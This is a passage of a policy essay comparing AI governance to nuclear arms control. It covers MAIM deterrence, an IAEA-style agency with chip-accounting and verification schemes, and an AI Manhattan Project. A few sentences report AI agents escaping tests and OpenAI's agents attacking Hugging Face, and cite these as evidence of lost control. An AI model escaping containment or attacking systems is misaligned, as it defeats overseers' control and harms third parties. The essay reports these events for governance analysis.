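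In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). The name adapts mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack if the other could always strike back. Under MAIM, as Hatz summarises it, each power's critical AI infrastructure is vulnerable to attack, which could deter both from trying to dominate the other with superintelligence. Attacks could range from covert hacking to bombing a data centre.

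| Step | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state fears | A nuclear first strike | A rival that gains lasting dominance through superintelligence |
| What it threatens | To destroy the attacker's cities afterwards | To wreck the rival's project before it succeeds |
| What it needs | Weapons that survive the first strike, for example on submarines | Spies who can find the project, and a way to damage it |
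| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | Data centres and their power supplies |
| Hoped-for result | Nobody attacks | Nobody seeks superintelligence alone |

The two look alike in outline, but they deter in different ways. Suppose a state gains *G* if its attempt succeeds and loses *L* if its rival carries out the threat, which happens with probability *s*. If the state simply weighs gains against losses, and gets zero for not trying, the attempt is worth making when:

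(1 − *s*)*G* − *sL* > 0

The threat deters only if the chance of retaliation, *s*, is greater than *G* / (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from attacking and *L* is the loss from retaliation. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), the loss is enormous. If the gain is 100 and the loss is 10,000, the threshold is 100 / 10,100, or about 1%, so even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack.

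With MAIM, the loser may forfeit only an expensive project. If the gain is still 100 and the loss is 20, the threshold rises to 100 / 120, or about 83%. Suppose the rival has an 80% chance of discovering the project and then a 70% chance of stopping it. The combined chance is 56%, which is too low. Three attempts at sabotage would raise the chance of stopping a known project to about 97%, but the combined chance would still be only 78%, because the rival might not discover the project. With these invented numbers, the threat can work only if the rival gets better at spying.

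A defender of MAIM can reply that sabotage might lead to war, which would make the loss much greater. If *L* is 200 instead of 20, the threshold falls to 33%, and the original 56% is enough. But then much of the deterrence comes from the old fear of war between nuclear powers. The calculation also assumes that a state loses nothing by holding back. A government convinced that its rival is secretly racing would see holding back as a loss, so it would be harder to deter.

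Timing is another problem. Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM it has to act beforehand, judging for itself what is happening inside someone else's data centre. It could mistake an ordinary commercial training run for a bid for dominance, or notice a real one too late.

Nuclear deterrence can also be used to argue for the opposite of MAIM, which depends on data centres staying exposed to attack. Hatz also describes a 2022 proposal by Seth Baum and colleagues in which states protect essential AI infrastructure by threatening to retaliate for attacks on it, so that rival AI powers can coexist fairly peacefully. A government that adopted both policies would be threatening to punish the same attacks it relied on for stability.

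Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* discusses how appropriate it is to compare superintelligence to nuclear weapons. Cold War deterrence developed around weapons that governments had tested and could count. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so strategists are guessing how valuable one would be and how close a rival is to having one.

### Where the differences matter

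Critics most often object that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. AI Frontiers argues that this difference is so basic that policy built on the nuclear analogy is conceptually flawed. The difference counts against export controls because a country that can't buy chips loses hospital software as well as cyberweapons. Mueller adds that controls on computing "chokepoints" can't work without extending to more and more of the digital economy.

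Defenders of the analogy can answer that nuclear technology has civilian uses too. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with peaceful nuclear energy to countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, offers a similar exchange. Participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. So AI's general usefulness makes denying it to other countries more expensive and less fair, but doesn't rule it out. It is a bigger problem for MAIM, which depends on states being able to tell a bid for dominance from normal business. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on nuclear verification to warn that definitions are "really annoying (and critical)".

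Critics also repeat Senator Dick Durbin's objection, from the 2023 hearing, that private companies, not governments, are building AI. If that meant governments had no power over AI, treaties and deterrence would both fail, since a state can't promise restraint for companies it doesn't control.

Events in 2026 suggest that governments have plenty of power when they choose to use it. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that in June the US government caused two of America's most capable models to become unavailable worldwide for 18 days. They were evidently Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, discusses in connection with restrictions on foreign nationals. Thompson argues that if AI is as powerful as Amodei claims, a private company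 can no more expect to control how governments use it than if it were making nuclear weapons. A defence ministry may therefore ask for a model by citing the same comparison that others use to argue for export controls.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticizes the analogy but thinks it helps show how much power a few individuals hold. An American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons and can do it from anywhere on Earth. The heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic likewise make consequential decisions about which models to release. Gibbons notes that the harm from a model comes later and less directly, when people misuse it on a large scale.

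Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, according to polling that Gibbons cites, and members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to strike first. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to take part in the decision. This suggests a rule that an AI company's chief executive shouldn't be able to release a dangerous model alone. Such a rule would be easier to follow for AI, since a president may have minutes to decide on a launch, while a company can usually wait a month to release a model. The decision matters more when a company publishes a model's weights, because it can't get them back, whereas it can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers.

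Gibbons, who wants to give the US government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, says the safety part of the comparison also deserves more analysis. Nuclear weapons designers must ensure that a weapon always works when ordered and never goes off otherwise. Under the American standard, the chance of a significant nuclear explosion must be below one in a million if the conventional explosive is accidentally set off at a single point. No AI developer can give a similarly trustworthy figure for the chance that an agent will escape from a test, and several agents have escaped. Lawmakers who wanted to copy the nuclear standard would therefore need a way to measure the risk before they could set a limit.

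The difference that most complicates non-proliferation is that anyone who obtains a model's weights can make as many copies as they like, while someone who obtains a bomb has only one. Sherman notes that export controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than controls on physical goods. Nuclear secrets also leaked, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed a stolen American design. But the Soviet Union couldn't test it until 1949, partly because it had to produce the plutonium. Defenders of chip controls hope that the need for hardware will slow rivals in the same way.

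This reply works fairly well until a model leaks. Stolen weights give a thief more than a design would, because they contain the results of training and the thief needs only enough chips to run them. Copying also weakens MAIM, since a backup of the model may survive elsewhere after a state bombs a data centre. Restrictions on chip sales and good security for weights therefore depend on each other, and a government that relies on only one leaves a large gap.

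Finally, critics say that no event has demonstrated the dangers of AI as Hiroshima demonstrated those of nuclear weapons. Pritzker regards the escapes of AI agents as a warning, Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", and Huang's estimate is zero. This disagreement is a bigger obstacle to an international agreement than to export controls, which a country can impose by itself. But even Hiroshima, a demonstration that nobody could dispute, did not lead to an international agreement on nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

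### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would control the raw materials for nuclear energy and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The plan built on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Robert Oppenheimer had helped to write. Baruch added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

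The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and rejected the plan. Boudreaux, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The lesson for AI is that a rival is unlikely to accept an agreement that locks in someone else's lead. China's leaders could see an American proposal to freeze AI development while America is ahead in much the same way, even if the proposal were sincere.

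One failure doesn't show that fairer terms would have succeeded. Stalin already had a bomb programme and might have refused any plan that let inspectors into the Soviet Union. In their history of the plan, Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the beginning of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. The safest conclusion is that unequal terms gave Moscow a good reason to refuse, and that a proposal for AI can at least avoid such terms.

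Boudreaux contrasts the plan with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. On this view, a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers have a similar understanding of what stability means and why restraint benefits them. That is rather discouraging, because the superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba before they reached such an understanding.

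Panda draws a more practical lesson from nuclear history, which is to do the technical work on verification now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. The audits and incident reports in Pritzker's Illinois law fit that argument better than the treaty he cited does.

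## Would an agency modelled on the IAEA work for AI?

Any treaty on AI would need somebody to check that governments and companies complied. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material, so people who want a global AI regulator often ask for "an IAEA for AI". The IAEA has fewer powers than many of them seem to assume. Its main technique, keeping accounts of dangerous material, would work fairly well for computer chips but very badly for the models that run on them.

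### What the IAEA does

Governments set up the IAEA in Vienna in 1957, after President Eisenhower proposed an agency to share the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology. Promoting those benefits is still a large part of its work, such as helping poorer countries treat cancer with radiation. It also writes safety standards for nuclear plants, but national regulators mostly decide whether to adopt them, and the IAEA can't shut down an unsafe reactor.

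The IAEA is best known for its safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspections it uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Inspectors try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" soon enough for other governments to react. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb, allowing for waste. In June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

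The accounting works like a shop's stocktaking:

missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 107 kg, then 3 kg is missing, at least on paper. But a plant that handles powders and liquids can't measure them exactly, and the typical error in the whole calculation might be 1% of the year's receipts, or 8 kg. To have a 95% chance of noticing a theft, while raising a false alarm only one year in twenty, inspectors would need the loss to be about 3.3 times that error:

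3.3 × 8 kg ≈ 26 kg

That is more than three significant quantities, so the IAEA also relies on seals, cameras and frequent visits.

Accurate accounts of declared nuclear material don't show whether a government has material it never declared. In the 1980s Iraq pursued a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a complex that inspectors were visiting. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more access to undeclared places. Countries can choose whether to sign it.

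The IAEA can't punish anyone either. Its board reports violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The board reported North Korea in 1993 for refusing an inspection, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Quartz, discussing an AI version, found the agency's mixed record not very reassuring. That seems a bit harsh, since far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s. However, alliances and the cost of a bomb also held countries back.

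### Counting chips, compute and weights

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium is scarce, hard to make and impossible to copy. An AI agency could count chips, the compute (amount of calculation) used to train a model, or the resulting weights.

| What to count | Nearest nuclear counterpart | What an inspector could check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Uranium | Serial numbers, location, power use | Chips missing from the register |
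| Training compute | The work centrifuges do to enrich uranium | Records of what the chips calculated | The same compute produces better models each year |
| Weights | None | Who can open the files | Perfect copies |

Chips are the most promising AI counterpart to nuclear material. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argue that governments can control hardware more easily than data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies make the best ones. In one respect, chips are easier to account for than plutonium, because inspectors can count them individually and avoid measurement error.

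Sastry and colleagues also see limits to the comparison with uranium. According to Hatz, they point out that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that there is no nuclear equivalent to releasing a trained model's weights. Companies had also sold millions of powerful chips before anyone proposed a register, so a new agency would start without a reliable inventory of existing chips.

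A compute threshold may look like a significant quantity, but it measures an activity and not an object. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. The threshold therefore corresponds to:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds on one chip, or about 290,000 chip-days

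A developer could perform the same amount of computation with 2,900 chips in 100 days or with 290 chips in just under three years. Eight kilograms of separated plutonium would worry an inspector even if nobody touched it, whereas 2,900 chips might be in use for something harmless, such as weather forecasting.

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also changes much more slowly than the amount of compute needed for a model. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and the IAEA has used a figure of 8 kg for decades, although some physicists think a skilled designer could manage with far less. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate it falls to an eighth in two years, as if a bomb that needed 8 kg of plutonium needed only 1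 kg two years later. An agency could keep lowering its compute threshold, but it would then have to inspect more and more ordinary computing.

The IAEA's stocktaking method would not work for model weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies it leaves the original behind, so the stocktaking formula would show nothing missing. Locks and access records can protect the file, but an inspector who arrives after a theft can't count the copies.

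### What an inspector could see

An inspector in a data centre sees rows of similar machines. The electricity meter shows how heavily they are being used, but not what they are computing.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model, proposes a way for inspectors to check what training a developer's chips have done. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on, a short code that identifies the weights without revealing them. The developer would keep a full record of each training run. Inspectors would choose some chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the developer to show which part of which run produced each one. They could then repeat a small piece of the training to see whether the fingerprint matched.

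This wouldn't require them to check every chip. If a developer with 100,000 registered chips used 1,000 of them for a secret run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips 95% of the time:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

But inspectors can sample only registered chips, so they would miss a secret training run on smuggled ones, much as the IAEA missed Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme.

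Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is the most hopeful well-known study. Baker examined how nuclear inspection had worked and concluded that the difficulties of inspecting AI could be reduced to a level that governments had already managed in the nuclear case. The conclusion applies mainly to AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips, and it depends on preparation. Engineers would need to develop affordable ways of checking the hardware without exposing secrets. Governments would also need to set up a partial inspection system early, so that they could quickly fill its gaps once they had the political will.

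Secrecy matters because rivals would be inspecting each other's most valuable technology. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The study found that sharing the more complex technologies took close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Inspecting an AI model in detail would presumably be at least as delicate.

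More recent designs are more detailed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, others use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and the rest rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Cheating would still be risky if one approach failed. But much of the necessary hardware still needs development, and nobody has tried it against a state determined to cheat.

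Checking where a chip is seems closer to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 km away by cable. This could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia is no longer there, but not what the chip is doing or who is renting it.

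Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because verification was practically impossible. He cited the secrecy of advanced projects, the number of users and how easily people can build AI into other systems. He is probably right about a comprehensive ban on AI. His argument is weaker against a rule that covers only the largest training runs, which need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity.

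Such a rule would still need a clear line between permitted and forbidden work. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which had a very similar first stage. The Americans therefore kept inspectors outside the factory at Votkinsk with equipment to see inside the missile canisters. Hatz reviews a study of that treaty by Hickey, who recommends making permitted AI systems technically easier to distinguish from restricted ones. An X-ray can show the difference between the two missiles, but two training runs may differ only in their data.

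### From OpenAI's proposal to the United Nations

In May 2023, six days after Sam Altman cited the IAEA to the US Senate, he and two colleagues wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Under their proposal, any project above a certain level of capability or compute would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, restrict their release, require audits, and test for compliance with safety standards. Companies could begin by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then pass their own laws.

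The agency OpenAI proposed would be much stronger than the IAEA, which has no say over whether a country may switch on a nuclear power station. But the proposal was narrow in other ways, since it exempted weaker models from licences and audits and let countries decide what an AI may say. OpenAI also argued that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might not work. But an authority that had to find every large AI project in the world would also need a lot of surveillance.

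Political support came quickly. The Port Stephens Examiner's *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog* reported that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, liked the idea and wanted Britain to be home to global AI safety regulation. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in June that he would favour an agency "inspired by" the IAEA, according to China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). He also announced an advisory body to consider the options.

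The advisory body decided against an agency for the time being. The recommendations in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), included an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments and a fund to help poorer countries. It added that governments might need an institution with the power to verify and enforce if the risks became more serious. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the report with moving the discussion from principles to the design of institutions. Hickok, Rotenberg and their colleagues work for a campaign group that had proposed a panel to the advisory body.

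In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel released a preliminary report there.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told RIA Novosti in an interview published on the second day of the Dialogue that he wasn't a great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He thought it almost impossible to take in everything happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put it all in one bag and pretend to govern it. He preferred some common criteria and direct work with leading companies to secure minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. Grossi had reason to avoid offending any of the three countries because he was running for UN Secretary-General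 (Council on Foreign Relations, *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*), but he also knows better than almost anyone what an inspectorate can do.

Altman was still making the comparison in 2026, but more loosely, speaking of coordination, which could mean much less than inspection. At a summit in New Delhi that February, he said the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", able to respond quickly to changing circumstances (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026)).

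In September, Ivonne A-Baki, a rival candidate for Secretary-General, called for the world to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. A-Baki is an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga. In the interview, as reported in Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she proposed no agency but wanted more public awareness and an agreement between the United States and China, whose presidents she said should cooperate rather than compete. Her comparison leaves unclear which rules would apply to which countries, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty has one set of rules for the five countries that already had the bomb and another for everyone else.

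On the same day, Guterres warned that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (AsiaOne, *UN chief urges global AI co-operation*, 2026). Six days later, he made AI regulation one of the main subjects of his last address to the General Assembly (Slodkowski, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, 2026).

His most specific request came on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked governments to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what the framework would include, such as shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, but the list doesn't include a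 new agency.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). In 2023 his model had been the IAEA, but by 2026 it was ordinary industrial regulation, which suggests that he had given up on an agency or thought the word "agency" would put governments off. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to meet the deadline. On 4 December the Security Council still hadn't agreed on a successor, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

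### Bodies that assess, set standards or enforce a ban

Many people consider the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) a better model than the IAEA because the OPCW's rules apply equally to all its members. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the OPCW, argue that the world has governed dangers from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI.

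| Model | Main function | What happens to a country that doesn't comply | Closest AI bodies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assesses research for governments | Nothing | UN scientific panel, International AI Safety Report |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Sets standards and audits national regulators | Other countries can restrict its airlines | Network of national AI institutes, voluntary technical standards |
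| IAEA | Accounts for material and inspects | A report to the Security Council | None |
| OPCW | Verifies a ban | Loss of membership rights, or a report to the UN | None |

The IPCC summarises published research on climate change and doesn't tell governments what to do. Its full assessments take several years, which would be far too slow for AI. The UN's AI panel works faster. It published its first thematic brief in September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents finished attacking Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now "come together in a real system" (Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026)).

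A shared assessment is useful because governments that disagree about the facts are unlikely to agree on a treaty. Bengio also led the separate International AI Safety Report, which about thirty countries supported and which was first published in full in January 2025. But neither group can require a company to hand over records, so both have to work with what others choose to reveal. An inspectorate could demand OpenAI's logs after an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

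ICAO writes standards for civil aviation, such as those for pilots' licences and the airworthiness of aircraft. It checks national regulators rather than airlines, and it can't fine anyone. Its standards matter because a country generally doesn't have to accept another's certificates unless they meet the minimum. If the United States decides that another country's oversight falls short, that country's airlines can't add routes to the United States.

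Robert Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), proposed something similar for AI. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulation met an agreed standard, and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. Two leaders at Bridgetown had related ideas. President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a recent declaration on AI security, to gain access to markets. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted to make buying a model conditional on a "kill switch" that would let her government cut it off in an emergency. Barbados has no frontier developer to inspect, but it could take part in a system like the ICAO's as a customer.

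No existing body is close to being an IAEA for AI. National AI institutes from countries including Britain, Japan and the United States have run joint tests of models since 2024 through a network that has since dropped "safety" from its name. The network can develop common methods, but no country has to follow them. The International Organization for Standardization publishes a voluntary standard for how companies manage AI systems. The European Commission is the closest to an inspector, and its powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act extend to American and Chinese companies that sell them in the EU. But it is a regional regulator and can't inspect a Chinese military laboratory.

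The OPCW model would suit governments that wanted to ban superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires every member, including the great powers, to give up chemical weapons. The OPCW confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile, an American one, in July 2023. It also inspects ordinary chemical plants, and any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, though none has done so.

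The convention also handles materials with both good and bad uses sensibly. It lists the most dangerous chemicals but also bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so chlorine can be used to treat swimming pools but not to fill shells. An AI treaty could likewise ban certain purposes for any model. Inspectors would then have to judge what a developer intended, which is difficult when the same training might make a model better at both programming and hacking. Superintelligence is also much harder to define than sarin, which has a known chemical formula.

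Several researchers in Hatz's review would combine functions from different models, or expect several overlapping bodies rather than a single agency. Overlapping bodies already exist in 2026, but they do a lot of assessment and very little enforcement.

### Who would let the inspectors in

The IAEA followed Hiroshima, and critics say governments won't accept inspection of AI without a similar shock. Even after Hiroshima, nuclear oversight took decades to develop, and AI could change radically in far less time. The agency opened twelve years after the bombing, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect after twenty-five, and the Additional Protocol came after fifty-two. The Baruch Plan, the one early attempt to create a much stronger body, failed.

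Baker proposes building part of the system before the crisis. If inspectors already had access to some data centres and a tested method of counting chips, governments could extend an existing arrangement in months instead of negotiating a new one. The IAEA's history supports this to some extent, because the Additional Protocol built on decades of routine inspections. But that history also suggests that governments add powers only after an embarrassing failure, and a failure with AI might not leave much time for reform.

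Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Most of Japan's nuclear power companies are private, and IAEA inspectors visit their reactors because the Japanese government agreed to it and made the companies comply. The US government could do the same with OpenAI or Anthropic. The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. ICAO takes about two years to adopt a typical standard, and several generations of models can come out in that time. An agency could leave the details to technical staff who can revise them quickly, though governments don't like giving international officials that much discretion.

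The biggest difficulty is that the IAEA mostly inspects countries that do not lead in AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France do not have to accept general safeguards, and they offer only the civilian sites they choose. This made some sense for a treaty meant to stop the bomb from spreading, but the most capable AI models come from the United States and China. A faithful copy of the IAEA would watch Brazil and Germany closely while leaving the two leaders largely alone. If it did catch one of the leaders breaking the rules, it would report to a Security Council where both have vetoes.

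The bargain behind the treaty doesn't transfer well to AI either. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspection partly in return for help with nuclear energy. Barbados might accept the same deal for AI, and the Bridgetown summit called for shared pools of computing power for poorer countries, but the United States and China don't need that kind of help. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, propose an "NPT+" that would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI, with rules on how they use it and a duty to share the benefits. Monitoring could be less intrusive, but the other countries would have to trust the ones with advanced AI.

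If the United States and China agreed to limit their largest training runs, they would probably rely on inspecting each other. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent for this than the IAEA. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk for about twenty-one years under two successive treaties, and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors spent thirteen years at a plant in Utah. Each side let the other in because it wanted to see the other's missiles. But the intermediate-range treaty collapsed in 2019, and New START, the last agreement limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, almost six years after its inspections stopped.

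## What does calling for an AI Manhattan Project commit a government to?

People who call for an AI Manhattan Project mostly want a government to speed up AI development. Taken literally, the comparison commits that government to buying one defined product, directing private companies' resources towards it and hiding much of the work from the public. The main American programme launched with this comparison does almost none of these things, and Congress has been reluctant to fund it.

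### What the original project was

Scientists had been warning since 1939 that Germany might be building an atomic bomb. In January 1942, a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt gave secret, tentative approval for an American one. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a comparison written for Congress, describes the project that followed, which the Army Corps of Engineers ran. Its laboratory at Los Alamos designed the bomb. The project enriched uranium at Oak Ridge and made plutonium at Hanford because nobody was sure which fuel it could produce in time. The army tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan that August.

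The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people, by the World Science Festival's count. It cost $2.2 billion, against an original estimate of about $148 million. Los Alamos, its most famous site, accounted for only about 4% of the money spent up to the end of 1945, according to Brookings. Most of the rest paid for factories to make bomb fuel. The comparison fits AI well in this respect, because AI companies also spend far more on chips and data centres than on researchers.

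The analogy fits less well on secrecy. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the project or visiting its sites. In February 1944 the leaders of Congress gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check", though they still knew almost nothing about what the money was for.

Stine wrote because some members of Congress wanted a "New Manhattan Project" for energy. She pointed out that the original had one goal and one customer, the government, whereas energy research had several, sometimes conflicting, goals, and private buyers would decide whether its products succeeded. The House rejected the energy proposal by 256 votes to 172. AI is more like energy than the bomb in both respects, since companies want it for many purposes, from programming to customer service, and its developers sell it to anyone who will pay.

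### Six times the share of GDP

The Manhattan Project's spending peaked in 1944, according to Brookings, and Stine puts the peak at 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP). In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated that the same share would be about $122 billion in mid-2025. That implies a GDP of $30.5 trillion, which would now be roughly $32 trillion if it has grown by about 5% since then.

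Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, adding up the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The two sums compare as follows:

Manhattan Project at its peak: 0.4% of GDP, or about $128 billion today

Four companies in 2026: $740 billion ÷ $32 trillion ≈ 2.3% of GDP

The companies' share is almost six times the Manhattan Project's. The comparison is rough because some of the money pays for data centres abroad or for Amazon's warehouses. But even if only half went on AI in the United States, the share would still be nearly three times as large.

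Investors are already paying for AI, whereas only a government would have paid for an atomic bomb in 1942, so a government that wanted an AI Manhattan Project would mainly have to supply control. Berg and Ho include government control in their definition, under which the US government starts the project, pools private computing resources and spends a share of GDP similar to that spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme.

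Berg and Ho estimated that an AI Manhattan Project could train a model with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 by the end of 2027. One version of their calculation assumed spending of $244 billion a year. The four companies now plan to invest three times that without any such project, but their money is spread over many data centres and many uses. Berg and Ho thought that putting the computing power under one organisation would by itself bring progress forward by about a year. Epoch AI, the research group that published their estimate, has since noted that businesses other than the leading AI developers use much of the world's AI computing power. A government could gather more of it, but only by taking it from those businesses.

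### What officials asked for and what they got

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, made the best-known official call for an AI Manhattan Project in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking.

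The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority. Suppliers must fill DX orders before others, so a chip maker might have had to delay commercial orders. All twelve commissioners approved the report, but two years later no such programme had publicly appeared.

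Gibbons recalls that in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". According to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, his department posted on X that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win. These were slogans with no budget attached. But the department runs the national laboratories that grew out of the original Manhattan Project, so it was an obvious home for a new project.

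*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the White House order that President Trump signed on 24 November 2025, called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Its instructions were more ordinary. The Energy Department was to combine federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI models in one platform, choose at least 20 scientific problems, and try to show the platform working on one of them within 270 days. The order doesn't mention AGI, and it provides for work with universities, companies and foreign scientists. It also makes the work subject to available funds in seven places, whereas the wartime project had practically unlimited funding.

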